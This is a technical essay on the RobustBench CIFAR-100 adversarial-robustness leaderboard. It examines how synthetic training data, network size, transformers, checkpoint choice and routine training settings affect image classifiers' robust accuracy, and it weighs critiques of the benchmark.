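For every network, RobustBench reports accuracy under AutoAttack and best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation that the maintainers have recorded. It ranks networks by their best-known robust accuracy.

First place on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard depends on which robust accuracy column is used. The MeanSparse entry leads in the AutoAttack column with 44.78%, but in the "best known" column it has 42.25%, behind the larger network of Wang and colleagues at 42.66%. The two columns differ for only two other networks, by 0.11 and 0.06 points.

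The best-known column also omits results from attacks other than MALT and AutoAE. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports results 0.04 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's for five other networks on the list. Four years later, RobustBench still showed the AutoAttack figure as the best known for all five. None of these corrections would change a network's rank, so the omission does little harm.

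A third column marks scores that may be too high. Croce and colleagues introduced it after studying the CIFAR-10 network with the unusual activation function, on which Square had worked far better than the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reach, and RobustBench flags the entry.

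No network on the CIFAR-100 list has this flag, although the column says "unknown" for six older ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because MeanSparse has no flag either, and its AutoAttack score was 2.53 points too high. The flag detects cases where Square succeeds and the gradient-based attacks fail, so it gives no warning if all four attacks fail on the same images.

### The CIFAR-100 list

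As of 3 April 2026, the list had 38 networks, up from 14 when Croce and colleagues described it. The networks' best-known robust accuracies range from 18.95% to 42.66%, and the top network scores 42.67% under AutoAttack. No entry comes from a paper published after 2024, so the list is of little use for judging what researchers have tried since.

The middle of the ranking is crowded, with the fifteen networks ranked 13th to 27th all between 30.0% and 32.6% robust accuracy. Those ranked 19th to 22nd are within 0.12 percentage points of each other, or 12 of the 10,000 test images. A network can therefore climb several places with an improvement too small to mean much.

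The top six entries all use 50 million synthetic training images, either directly or through a network they build on. None of the other 32 is listed with more than 1 million. The entries ranked first, second, third and sixth also contain a WideResNet-70-16. The six recipes are unusually similar for this list, and they probably rank high more because of what they share than because of what is new in each.

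The extra-data column hides this similarity because it counts only real photographs from outside CIFAR-100. The two networks of Wang and colleagues are listed as using no extra data, though each trained on 50 million synthetic images. This convention can be defended, since the image generator itself learned only from the CIFAR-100 training set. But a reader who selects "no extra data" to make a fair comparison will get networks whose training sets differ a thousandfold in size. The amount of synthetic data appears only in the notes under each title.

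Fourteen entries use a WideResNet-34-10, the most common architecture on the list and the best place to look for progress in training methods. Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, reached 28.86% on this architecture. The best WideResNet-34-10 on the list, from 2024, reached 32.52%, a gain of 3.66 points in about four years. Neither used extra photographs or synthetic data, but some of the gain may be due to different training settings. On the WideResNet-70-16, the best score without extra photographs rose from 30.03% to 42.67% between 2020 and 2023, as synthetic data came into use.

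### Pairs of rows as natural experiments

Some pairs of entries differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much that difference matters. The gaps below are in percentage points and come from subtracting RobustBench's figures. RobustBench doesn't publish the gaps. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| What changes | Networks compared | Robust accuracy | Difference | Change in clean accuracy |
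|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Wang, 28-10 and 70-16 | 38.83 → 42.67 | +3.84 | +2.64 |
| Size | Rebuffi, 28-10 and 70-16 | 32.06 → 34.64 | +2.58 | +1.15 |
| Extra real data | Gowal, 70-16, without and with | 30.03 → 36.88 | +6.85 | +8.29 |
| Loss function | Wang and Cui, both 28-10 | 38.83 → 39.18 | +0.35 | +1.27 |
| Augmentation | Cui, 34-10, without and with AutoAugment | 31.91 → 32.52 | +0.61 | +0.17 |

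These pairs are natural experiments in a loose sense. Nobody set them up to isolate a cause, and they may also differ in settings that RobustBench doesn't list, such as batch size and training length.

Size is the easiest to check, because Wang and colleagues report their settings. Their smaller network trained for 1,600 epochs with a batch size of 2,048, and the larger one for 2,000 epochs with a batch size of 1,024. An epoch is 50,000 images for both, regardless of how much synthetic data is available. The larger network therefore processed 25% more images and made about 98,000 weight updates, compared with 39,000 for the smaller one. Some of the 3.84-point gap could come from this extra training.

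Wang and colleagues also trained both sizes on 1 million synthetic images, with the same batch size and number of epochs. These networks aren't on RobustBench, but in the paper's own AutoAttack runs they scored 35.65% and 38.69%, a gap of 3.04 points. The two networks from Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues, also trained on 1 million synthetic images with equal settings, differ by 2.58 points. With that much data, the larger network probably adds about three points. The rest of the 3.84 points may be due to the longer training, or large networks may benefit more from large datasets.

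The biggest difference in the table comes from extra photographs. Sven Gowal and colleagues trained two WideResNet-70-16 networks, and the one with additional real images was 6.85 points more robust and 8.29 points more accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues report a batch size of 512 and 200 epochs for the network without extra images. The other network may have trained for longer, since a larger dataset usually takes more training to use fully, so the photographs may not account for all of the gain. The gain is still larger than the spread among the 15 networks clustered in the middle of the list.

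Changing the loss function made far less difference. Jiequan Cui and colleagues proposed the decoupled KL loss, a modified form of the Kullback–Leibler term in TRADES. Their WideResNet-28-10 scored 0.35 points higher than the one from Wang and colleagues, which was also trained on 50 million synthetic images. That is a difference of 35 images out of 10,000, which could be due to chance. With best-known figures, the difference is 0.41 points. The two models may also differ in batch size, training length and other parts of the training setup, in which case the effect of the loss alone could be larger or smaller than 0.35 points, or even negative.

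AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations, gave Cui and colleagues a larger improvement than their loss gave over Wang and colleagues' network. The two comparisons use different architectures and amounts of data, so they don't prove that augmentation matters more than the loss, but they do show how easily a routine part of training can have a larger effect than the part named in a paper's title.

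A single method can also occupy several ranks. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020), or LBGAT, has four entries, three of them with a WideResNet-34-10. Raising one setting of the method, α, from 0 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 27.16% to 29.33% and lowered clean accuracy from 70.25% to 60.64%. The network with α = 6 ranks six places higher, but anyone who also cares about clean accuracy might reasonably prefer the one with α = 0.

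The third of these networks adds adversarial weight perturbation and scores 31.20%, an apparent gain of 1.87 points. However, the RobustBench team tested it at 8/255, while the other two have the slightly easier limit of 0.031. Its identifier in RobustBench's model collection also suggests that it used a different α, 9. The pair therefore differs in at least three respects, and the leaderboard notes mention only two of them.

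### What "state of the art" can mean

Some published claims for CIFAR-100 are higher than the 42.66% at the top of the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 44.07% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.45% on clean images, about 1.4 and 7.2 points higher than the leading RobustBench network. They use a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other.

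There are reasons to treat this figure as provisional. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and their paper has no link to code or weights, so others can't easily repeat the test. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* also reports that the softmax calculations inside transformers can produce numbers too small for the computer to store, which masks the gradients and weakens attacks such as PGD. Nobody has shown that this happened with the 44.07% network. RobustBench already lists three transformers of another design, none of them flagged, so transformers can be tested independently.

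Other lists give still higher figures. HyperAI's *Adversarial Attack On Cifar 100* page, which collects published results, has two entries, 47.85% and 51.28%. Both come from the paper *Ensemble everything everywhere*, and neither is on RobustBench. Figures on such pages are only as reliable as the original papers' evaluations, and AutoAttack often overestimates the robustness of unusual designs.

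Several results could count as the state of the art on CIFAR-100, depending on how much evidence is required. The safest is 42.66%, because the RobustBench team tested the network independently and other researchers have since attacked it with little success. The 44.07% result is plausible but needs the same scrutiny.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on which category of network it is measured against. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of 8.03 points over the previous state of the art, meaning the best network trained without external data, at 34.64%. The improvement was 5.79 points over the best earlier network of any kind, which Gowal and colleagues trained with extra photographs, at 36.88%. Both figures are correct, and Wang and colleagues include both earlier networks in their summary table, but their abstract gives only the larger improvement.

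The top entry on the list is not necessarily the best that known methods can do. Wu and colleagues point out that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the leading CIFAR-10 network, ran no experiments on CIFAR-100. Their recipe, which used 300 million synthetic images of better quality and 10,000 epochs of training, might well beat 42.66% if applied to CIFAR-100. RobustBench also has no CIFAR-100 list for the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of a perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value, so claims of ℓ2 robustness on this dataset have no comparable public ranking.

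### Are the perturbations too easy to detect?

A more basic objection is that the benchmark's attacks are unrealistically strong. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that even a simple program can recognise perturbations of 8/255, so in practice a system could reject such images before classifying them.

They tested this on a WideResNet-28-10 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 79%. AutoAttack succeeded on every image. They then computed the Fourier transform of each image, which separates it into coarse and fine patterns, and trained simple classifiers to tell attacked images from clean ones using the strength of each pattern. Perturbations that look random to a person clearly change these strengths. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) detected all the AutoAttack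 images, while a simpler logistic regression missed 8.67% of them.

Lorenz and colleagues propose scoring attacks by the share of images that both fool the network and escape the detector:

$$\mathrm{ASRD}=\mathrm{FNR}\times\mathrm{ASR}.$$

ASR is the attack's success rate without a detector, and FNR is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. By this measure, AutoAttack scored 0% against the random forest. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both search for the smallest perturbation that works, scored 46% and 10.33% respectively. When the detector used the network's internal signals instead of the image, these two attacks scored 54% and 55%.

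These results show that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to recognise when the attacker makes no effort to hide them. They don't show that a detector would stop an attacker. In a white-box threat model the attacker knows about the detector $D$ as well as the network, and would look for a perturbation that gets past both:

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c\neq y,\qquad D(x+\delta)<\tau,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

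where τ is the score at which the detector raises an alarm. One way to do this is to climb the loss $L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda D(x+\delta)$, which rewards errors by the network and penalises suspicion by the detector. Lorenz and colleagues report no attack of this kind. Such attacks have worked before: in 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors. A random forest would need a smooth substitute or a gradient-free search, because its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. That is exactly the property that RobustBench's rules exclude.

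Their data already show two further problems with the detector. It missed about half of the DeepFool attacks, even though DeepFool was not designed to evade it. It also raised false alarms. If half the test images were clean, the random forest's published F1 score of 95.24% implies that it rejected about one clean image in ten, which would be a serious loss of ordinary accuracy.

The network that Lorenz and colleagues attacked was also undefended, so tiny perturbations were enough to fool it. Every network on the CIFAR-100 list has some form of robust training, so an attacker would generally need larger changes, and DeepFool might not evade detection as well. The 8/255 limit is a maximum, so a network that keeps the correct label throughout the allowed region keeps it under smaller perturbations too, including those too faint to detect.

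Their doubts about practical relevance are harder to answer. In their tests on larger photographs, gradient-based attacks generally became easier to detect as resolution increased from 32 to 128 pixels, so results on CIFAR images may not apply to the image sizes real systems use.

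## How much comes from data and model size

The leaderboard pairs suggest that data and network size matter more than the choice of loss function. But the networks in a pair often differ in other settings too, so studies that deliberately vary data, size or training length give better evidence. Few such studies cover CIFAR-100, and several of the most informative experiments used only CIFAR-10.

### From photographs to synthetic images

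Gowal and colleagues' pair of networks from 2020 showed how much extra photographs can add, but such photographs are not always available.

In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues used a million synthetic images instead. They generated these with a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which learns to remove noise from pictures and makes new ones by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. Their DDPM did not generate images by class, so a separate classifier predicted each image's label. On CIFAR-100, their WideResNet-70-16 was 4.61 points more robust than Gowal and colleagues' network trained without extra photographs, but it also trained for 800 epochs instead of 200.

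Larger networks are clearly more robust, but each further point takes many more weights. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained smaller networks on a million synthetic images, and RobustBench lists their PreActResNet-18 at 28.50%, 3.56 points below their WideResNet-28-10. Their WideResNet-70-16 gains another 2.58 points over the WideResNet-28-10, but it has more than seven times as many weights, 267 million instead of 36 million.

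### A better image generator

Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM (elucidating diffusion model). For CIFAR-100, they trained EDM from scratch on the 50,000 training images alone. EDM takes the desired class as an input, so each generated image's label is the class they asked for.

The set of 1 million images was selected from 5 million generated images, 50,000 per class, each made with 25 denoising steps. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 scored every image by the model's confidence, and the top 10,000 in each class were kept. The set of 50 million was not filtered this way.

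Every training batch mixed real and synthetic images in a fixed ratio, 3:7 for the smaller set and 2:8 for the larger one. With the larger set, each epoch used 10,000 real images and 40,000 synthetic ones. Training used the TRADES loss with β = 5 and a ten-step PGD attack.

Wang and colleagues compare the two generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses features from an image-recognition network to measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. A lower FID is better. On CIFAR-100, DDPM has an FID of 5.58 and EDM has 2.09.

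The table shows how the WideResNet-70-16 improved on CIFAR-100 as synthetic data came into use. The Pang row comes from a 2022 paper by Tianyu Pang, who also co-authored the EDM study.

| Study | Synthetic images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | none | 512 | 200 | 60.86 | 30.03 |
| Pang | 1 million, DDPM | 512 | 400 | 63.99 | 33.65 |
| Rebuffi | 1 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 800 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
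| Wang | 1 million, EDM | 512 | 400 | 70.21 | 38.69 |
| Wang | 50 million, EDM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 75.22 | 42.67 |

Pang's network and Wang's smaller-data network had the same architecture, number of synthetic images, batch size and number of epochs. Wang's, which used EDM images, was 5.04 points more robust. On the WideResNet-28-10, the difference was 4.25 points. Pang also used a different loss, so the images may not explain the whole difference. But Rebuffi's network trained for twice as long as Wang's and was still 4.05 points less robust. Better synthetic images therefore probably add four to five points on CIFAR-100, more than any change of loss function on the leaderboard.

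Some of this gain may come from better labels rather than better images. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 63.35% when EDM took the class as an input and 62.45% when it didn't. Without the class input, a classifier had to label the generated images. That classifier was right on 96.15% of CIFAR-10 test images, but the equivalent classifier for CIFAR-100 was right on only 80.47%, so labelling errors probably do more harm on CIFAR-100.

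Improving the quality of synthetic images raises robust accuracy substantially when the images are poor, but has little effect once they are good. With five denoising steps on CIFAR-10, FID was 35.54 and robust accuracy was 57.78%. Ten steps lowered FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81%, and another ten steps added only half a point of accuracy. Even the five-step images helped, since the same network reached at best 54.37% without synthetic data.

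### More images or longer training

When Wang and colleagues went from 1 million to 50 million synthetic images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 3.98 points for the large network and 3.18 for the small one, but they also changed the number of epochs, the batch size, the mix and the filter. The filter matters because the smaller set contains the 1 million images, out of 5 million, that a classifier found easiest to label. For this reason, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), a study of provable defences, took a random million from the same 5 million.

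Wang and colleagues tried only these two set sizes on CIFAR-100. They ran their full ablation by number of images on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs throughout. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the last epoch and at the best epoch, which they chose using held-out images.

| Synthetic images (CIFAR-10) | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
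|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The first row shows robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training while the training loss still improves. Adding half a million synthetic images removes this fall and adds 8.4 points, while the next 49.5 million images add only 1.8.

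Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the network's limited capacity. Another reason is that training never used most of the images in a set of 50 million. Each epoch used 35,000 synthetic images, so 400 epochs used at most 14 million.

Longer training helps more when the training set is large. With 20 million synthetic images and a batch size of 2,048, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 66.60% after 1,200 and 67.30% after 2,400. Without synthetic data, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%. Extra images also helped more with longer training. Going from 1 million to 5 million images added 0.70 points in the 400-epoch setting, but 1.44 points with 800 epochs and a batch size of 1,024.

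This makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. On CIFAR-10, the small network gained 1.18 points when only the number of images rose, from 1 million to 50 million, and another 2.64 points when it also trained for 1,600 epochs with larger batches. If CIFAR-100 behaves similarly, about a third of the small network's 3.18-point gain there comes from the images alone, and the rest also requires longer training. This is only a guess, because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many photographs per class and may benefit more from extra images.

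It is also unclear how far the benefit extends beyond small images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvements from earlier attempts on ImageNet as limited.

### The transformer result at equal training length

The transformer that reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100 is a good test of how training length can affect a claim about architecture. Wu and colleagues used the 50 million images from Wang and colleagues, so the two groups' training data were nearly the same. They trained two vision transformers with patches of two by two pixels, ViT-B/2 with 85 million weights and ViT-L/2 with 302 million.

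| Dataset | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 2,000 | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 77.92 | 42.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 | 6,000 | 82.45 | 44.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
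| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The claimed gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 1.40 points. The only comparison available at equal training length, between ViT-B/2 and the WideResNet, shows a gain of 0.07 points, or seven test images. The gain in clean accuracy falls from 7.23 points to 2.70, which is still substantial.

This comparison somewhat disadvantages the transformer, because ViT-B/2 has less than a third as many weights as the WideResNet and needs 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion. Equal robustness with little more than half the computation is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the transformer is more robust. The comparison lacks a ViT-L/2 trained on CIFAR-100 for 2,000 epochs.

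Wu and colleagues ran that experiment on CIFAR-10. ViT-L/2 led the WideResNet by 1.48 points after 2,000 epochs and by 4.28 after 10,000, so only about a third of the final lead remains when both models train for the same number of epochs.

A second estimate comes from the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues that also trained for 10,000 epochs. It scored 1.26 points below ViT-L/2, despite having six times as many synthetic images and a better FID (1.65, compared with 1.82 for Wang and colleagues' images). A transformer of this size therefore probably adds one to two points over a WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

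Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, from SGD to Lion. To check whether this explained the gain, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with Lion on CIFAR-10. It scored 67.42%, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' SGD version, so the change probably didn't cause the gain.

Their loss settings matter a little more. On CIFAR-10 they used β = 3 and strong label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. With Wang and colleagues' β and label smoothing, ViT-B/2 scored 71.07%, which cuts its lead over the large WideResNet from 0.62 to 0.38 points. On CIFAR-100, both studies used β = 5.

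On the same hardware, ViT-B/2 completed 10.34 training steps per second and ViT-L/2 completed 3.18. ViT-L/2 also trained for three times as many epochs, so it took nearly ten times as long to train, and its robust accuracy was 1.33 points higher (44.07% against 42.74%). Nobody knows what the WideResNet-70-16 would score on CIFAR-100 after 6,000 epochs, so the architecture could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the 1.40-point gain.

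### A projected ceiling on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a scaling law to estimate how far more data and larger networks could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. The scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts robust accuracy from the size of the network and the size and quality of the synthetic dataset.

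*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the formula as predicting that robust accuracy rises with scale but levels off near 90%. Better synthetic images give more robustness for the same computation, while poor ones limit the benefit of scale. The best network from the study is about 16 points below this ceiling, so the 90% figure is a long extrapolation.

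The ceiling comes partly from the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed perturbed images to people, who mislabelled some because they no longer looked like their original class. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct. If an attack within the 8/255 limit can make a share $q$ of test images look like another class to people, a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most $1-q$.

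This finding weakens the assumption that an image's correct label stays the same under every perturbation within the usual budget. Current comparisons are still meaningful, because the best networks fail on many more images than they would at the ceiling.

The 90% figure doesn't apply to CIFAR-100. The formula's constants come from CIFAR-10 runs, where the classifier and the image generator had far more photographs per class. The share $q$ is probably also larger on CIFAR-100, because people would disagree about some of its more similar classes even without an attack. The ceiling for CIFAR-100 is therefore probably lower than 90%, but estimating it would require new training runs and a new human study.

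### Do large synthetic sets inflate the scores?

A more serious objection is that synthetic data might make the benchmark too easy. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) first describes very large synthetic sets as "potentially introducing systematic optimistic bias", but later treats this bias as something that recent work has shown. Its source is *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author and so is not independent support.

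Pan and colleagues argue that generating millions of images naturally produces some that nearly duplicate test images. They report three findings:

- Synthetic sets are more similar to the test set than the original training data are.
- The test images that benefit most from synthetic training are those with the highest similarity scores.
- Training on about 1% of the synthetic images, the most similar ones, can give robustness comparable to training on the whole set.

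The first finding is what one would expect from dataset size alone. For $N$ points drawn at random from a $d$-dimensional distribution, the typical distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$. With $d=20$, a thousand times as many points would bring the nearest neighbour about 29% closer. Fifty million new photographs would have the same effect without being considered a leak. Showing that the effect is specific to synthetic images would require comparing sets of equal size.

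There is also a limit on what a generator can know. If it learns only from the training set, then

$$P(G\mid D_{\mathrm{train}},D_{\mathrm{test}})=P(G\mid D_{\mathrm{train}}),$$

where $G$ is the synthetic set. In words, once the training photographs are fixed, the test photographs have no influence on what the generator produces. It may happen to produce something close to a test image, but only because it has learned what such pictures look like. Near-copies of test images within the training set could get through, but a network trained without synthetic data sees those too. The equation would fail if someone tuned the generator on test images, but Wang and colleagues chose their CIFAR-100 sampling steps by FID against the training set.

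The second finding is consistent with the bias claim, but ordinary learning would explain it equally well. A network usually improves most on images that resemble its new training examples, whether those are photographs or synthetic.

The third finding is the most striking, but its meaning depends on how the 1% was chosen. If the selection used the test images, it added information about them that the full set doesn't contain. A small set can also do well without that information. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ablation, half a million images, 1% of the largest set, came within 1.8 points of the full 50 million at 400 epochs.

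Generated images are also more useful when they resemble real photographs in general. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, sorted 6 million DDPM images for CIFAR-10 into ten equal groups by how easily a trained network could tell them from real ones. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. The group hardest to tell from real photographs gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than the easiest.

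A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could split the test set in half, choose the synthetic images most similar to one half, train on them, and measure robust accuracy on both halves. The gain should appear mainly in the half used for selection if near-duplicates are responsible, and about equally in both halves if the model simply learns the classes better from the images. A newly collected test set would be a stronger check.

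The claim that synthetic data inflate CIFAR-100 scores is unproven. But part of the gain may disappear on photographs from elsewhere, because the generator imitates the collection from which both the training and the test photographs came. The scores would then be a poor guide to robustness in general, even if they are correct for the CIFAR-100 test set.

### What a matched budget would have to count

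Wang and colleagues call their comparisons fair because an epoch takes the same time with or without synthetic images. That is true for one epoch at a given batch size. It leaves out the number of epochs and the cost of making the images. A fuller account of the total cost is roughly

$$C = C_{\mathrm{gen}} + N\,c_{\mathrm{sample}} + E\,n\,(K+2)\,c_{\mathrm{pass}}.$$

$C_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the compute used to train the generator, and $c_{\mathrm{sample}}$ is the compute used to make each of the $N$ synthetic images. The last term is the compute for adversarial training, with $E$ epochs of $n$ images each and $K$ attack steps per image. $c_{\mathrm{pass}}$ is the compute needed to run one image forward and backward through the classifier, and the factor of 2 accounts for the clean and perturbed versions in the TRADES update.

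The running times in Wang and colleagues' paper are enough to estimate the last two terms for their 50-million-image networks. The figures below are in GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 processors and are calculated on the assumption that generation time grows in proportion to the number of images.

| | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 50 million images | 549 | 549 |
| Adversarial training | 368 | 2,648 |
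| Total | 917 | 3,197 |

Making the images took about one and a half times as much computation as training the smaller network, and about a fifth as much as training the larger one. Neither figure includes training the generator, for which Wang and colleagues give no time, or the runs they used to choose settings.

Whether to count the first two terms of the formula depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues released their images, and Wu and colleagues reused them. When two methods train on the same released set, only the third term needs to match. The first two also count when one of the networks is trained on the 50,000 photographs alone.

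Giving that network the same number of GPU-hours isn't straightforward either. Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that training for more epochs without more images can reduce robustness, so the extra hours would have to go into a larger network or a stronger attack during training. Researchers who only want to compare training methods can avoid the problem by excluding synthetic data and fixing the network and number of epochs, as Pan and Yao do.

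## Comparisons of training methods under one recipe

Fixing the network, the data and the number of epochs removes the largest differences between two CIFAR-100 results, but the comparison can still be unfair. Robust accuracy also depends on which epoch's weights the researcher keeps and on routine settings such as weight decay, and either can change the score by more than most new methods do.

### Robust overfitting

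A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any, so few researchers worry about which one they keep. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the choice matters a great deal in adversarial training.

For CIFAR-100, a PreActResNet-18 was trained for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked soon after the first cut and then fell.

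| CIFAR-100 checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for robust accuracy | 52.7 | 28.1 |
| Average of the last five epochs | 54.1 | 21.4 |

The later epochs cost 6.7 points of robust accuracy and added 1.4 points of clean accuracy. A researcher who watched only clean accuracy would therefore have kept the wrong checkpoint. (The paper's text says that clean accuracy fell too, but its figures show this only for a second CIFAR-100 network, trained with an ℓ2 budget.)

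Rice and colleagues tested ways to reduce overfitting on CIFAR-10. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. They also tried penalties on large weights, cutout (which masks a square of the image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). With the best setting of each, robust accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2%. Early stopping (keeping an earlier checkpoint) gave 53.1%. Only early stopping combined with extra images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

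Choosing the early-stopping checkpoint by its test score tunes on the test set, and with 200 epochs to pick from, some of the highest score will be luck. Holding out some training images and choosing by accuracy on those avoids this problem. When Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the chosen checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, just below the 53.3% of the checkpoint with the best test score. Their 28.1% for CIFAR-100 is the best test score of any checkpoint, so it is probably slightly high.

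### The weakest network on the leaderboard

The PreActResNet-18 from the same study is last on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list at 18.95%, about nine points below its published 28.1%. The two figures seem to belong to different checkpoints, and robust overfitting probably explains most of the drop.

Croce and Hein measured 53.83% clean accuracy on the network they tested, and 20.57% under APGD with cross-entropy. Those figures are close to the 54.1% and 21.4% of the last five epochs. The best checkpoint had slightly lower clean accuracy, 52.7%, but its 28.1% under PGD-10 is far above the 20.57% they measured. Judging from these numbers, the network on the leaderboard is almost certainly a late checkpoint. If so, about 6.7 points of the 9.15-point drop come from the change of checkpoint, and only about 2.5 from the stronger attack.

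The late checkpoint scored 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. The gap was 5.2 points in a similar network that Pan and Yao trained with plain PGD. Subtracting these gaps from the best checkpoint's 28.1% gives a rough estimate of about 23% to 26% for its AutoAttack score.

Suppose a new method reaches 26% with the same network and data. A paper could report a gain of seven points over the leaderboard entry, even though keeping an earlier checkpoint of the old method might have produced most or nearly all of that gain. Similarly, the pre-trained WideResNet-28-10 leads the leaderboard entry by 9.5 points under AutoAttack, but would probably lead that earlier checkpoint by only three to six points.

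### TRADES and the stopping point

Checkpoint choice had already distorted a well-known comparison on CIFAR-10. The released TRADES code stops training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust accuracy is close to its peak. Mądry and colleagues ran plain adversarial training for the full 200 epochs. Rice and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each method and recorded robust accuracy under PGD both at the early stopping point and at the end of training.

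| CIFAR-10 | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 55.0 | 49.4 |

Plain training leads TRADES by 1.8 points when both are evaluated at their best checkpoints, while TRADES leads by 0.8 points when both are evaluated at their final checkpoints. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the final checkpoint from plain training gives TRADES a lead of 6.4 points.

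Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent methods. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the two methods they compared also used different training settings.

### Weight decay and other routine settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings used by 21 published methods, all for CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. Only two of the methods stopped training early.

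The methods also differed in weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. These values look almost interchangeable, and few readers would check them before comparing two papers.

Pang and colleagues then reran plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time and keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The first four rows below are for a WideResNet-34-10 and the last three are for a ResNet-18.

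| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 85.87 → 86.07 | 46.43 → 52.19 |
| Weight decay, 0.0002 to 0.0005 | 86.14 → 86.07 | 48.72 → 52.19 |
| Label smoothing, none to 0.2 | 86.07 → 86.09 | 52.19 → 53.00 |
| Batch normalisation, train to evaluation mode | 86.07 → 87.38 | 52.19 → 51.93 |
| Gradual rise of the learning rate over 10 epochs | 82.52 → 82.45 | 48.51 → 48.26 |
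| Optimiser, SGD to Adam | 82.52 → 83.20 | 48.51 → 44.04 |
| Fewer attack steps early in training | 82.52 → 86.52 | 48.51 → 46.60 |

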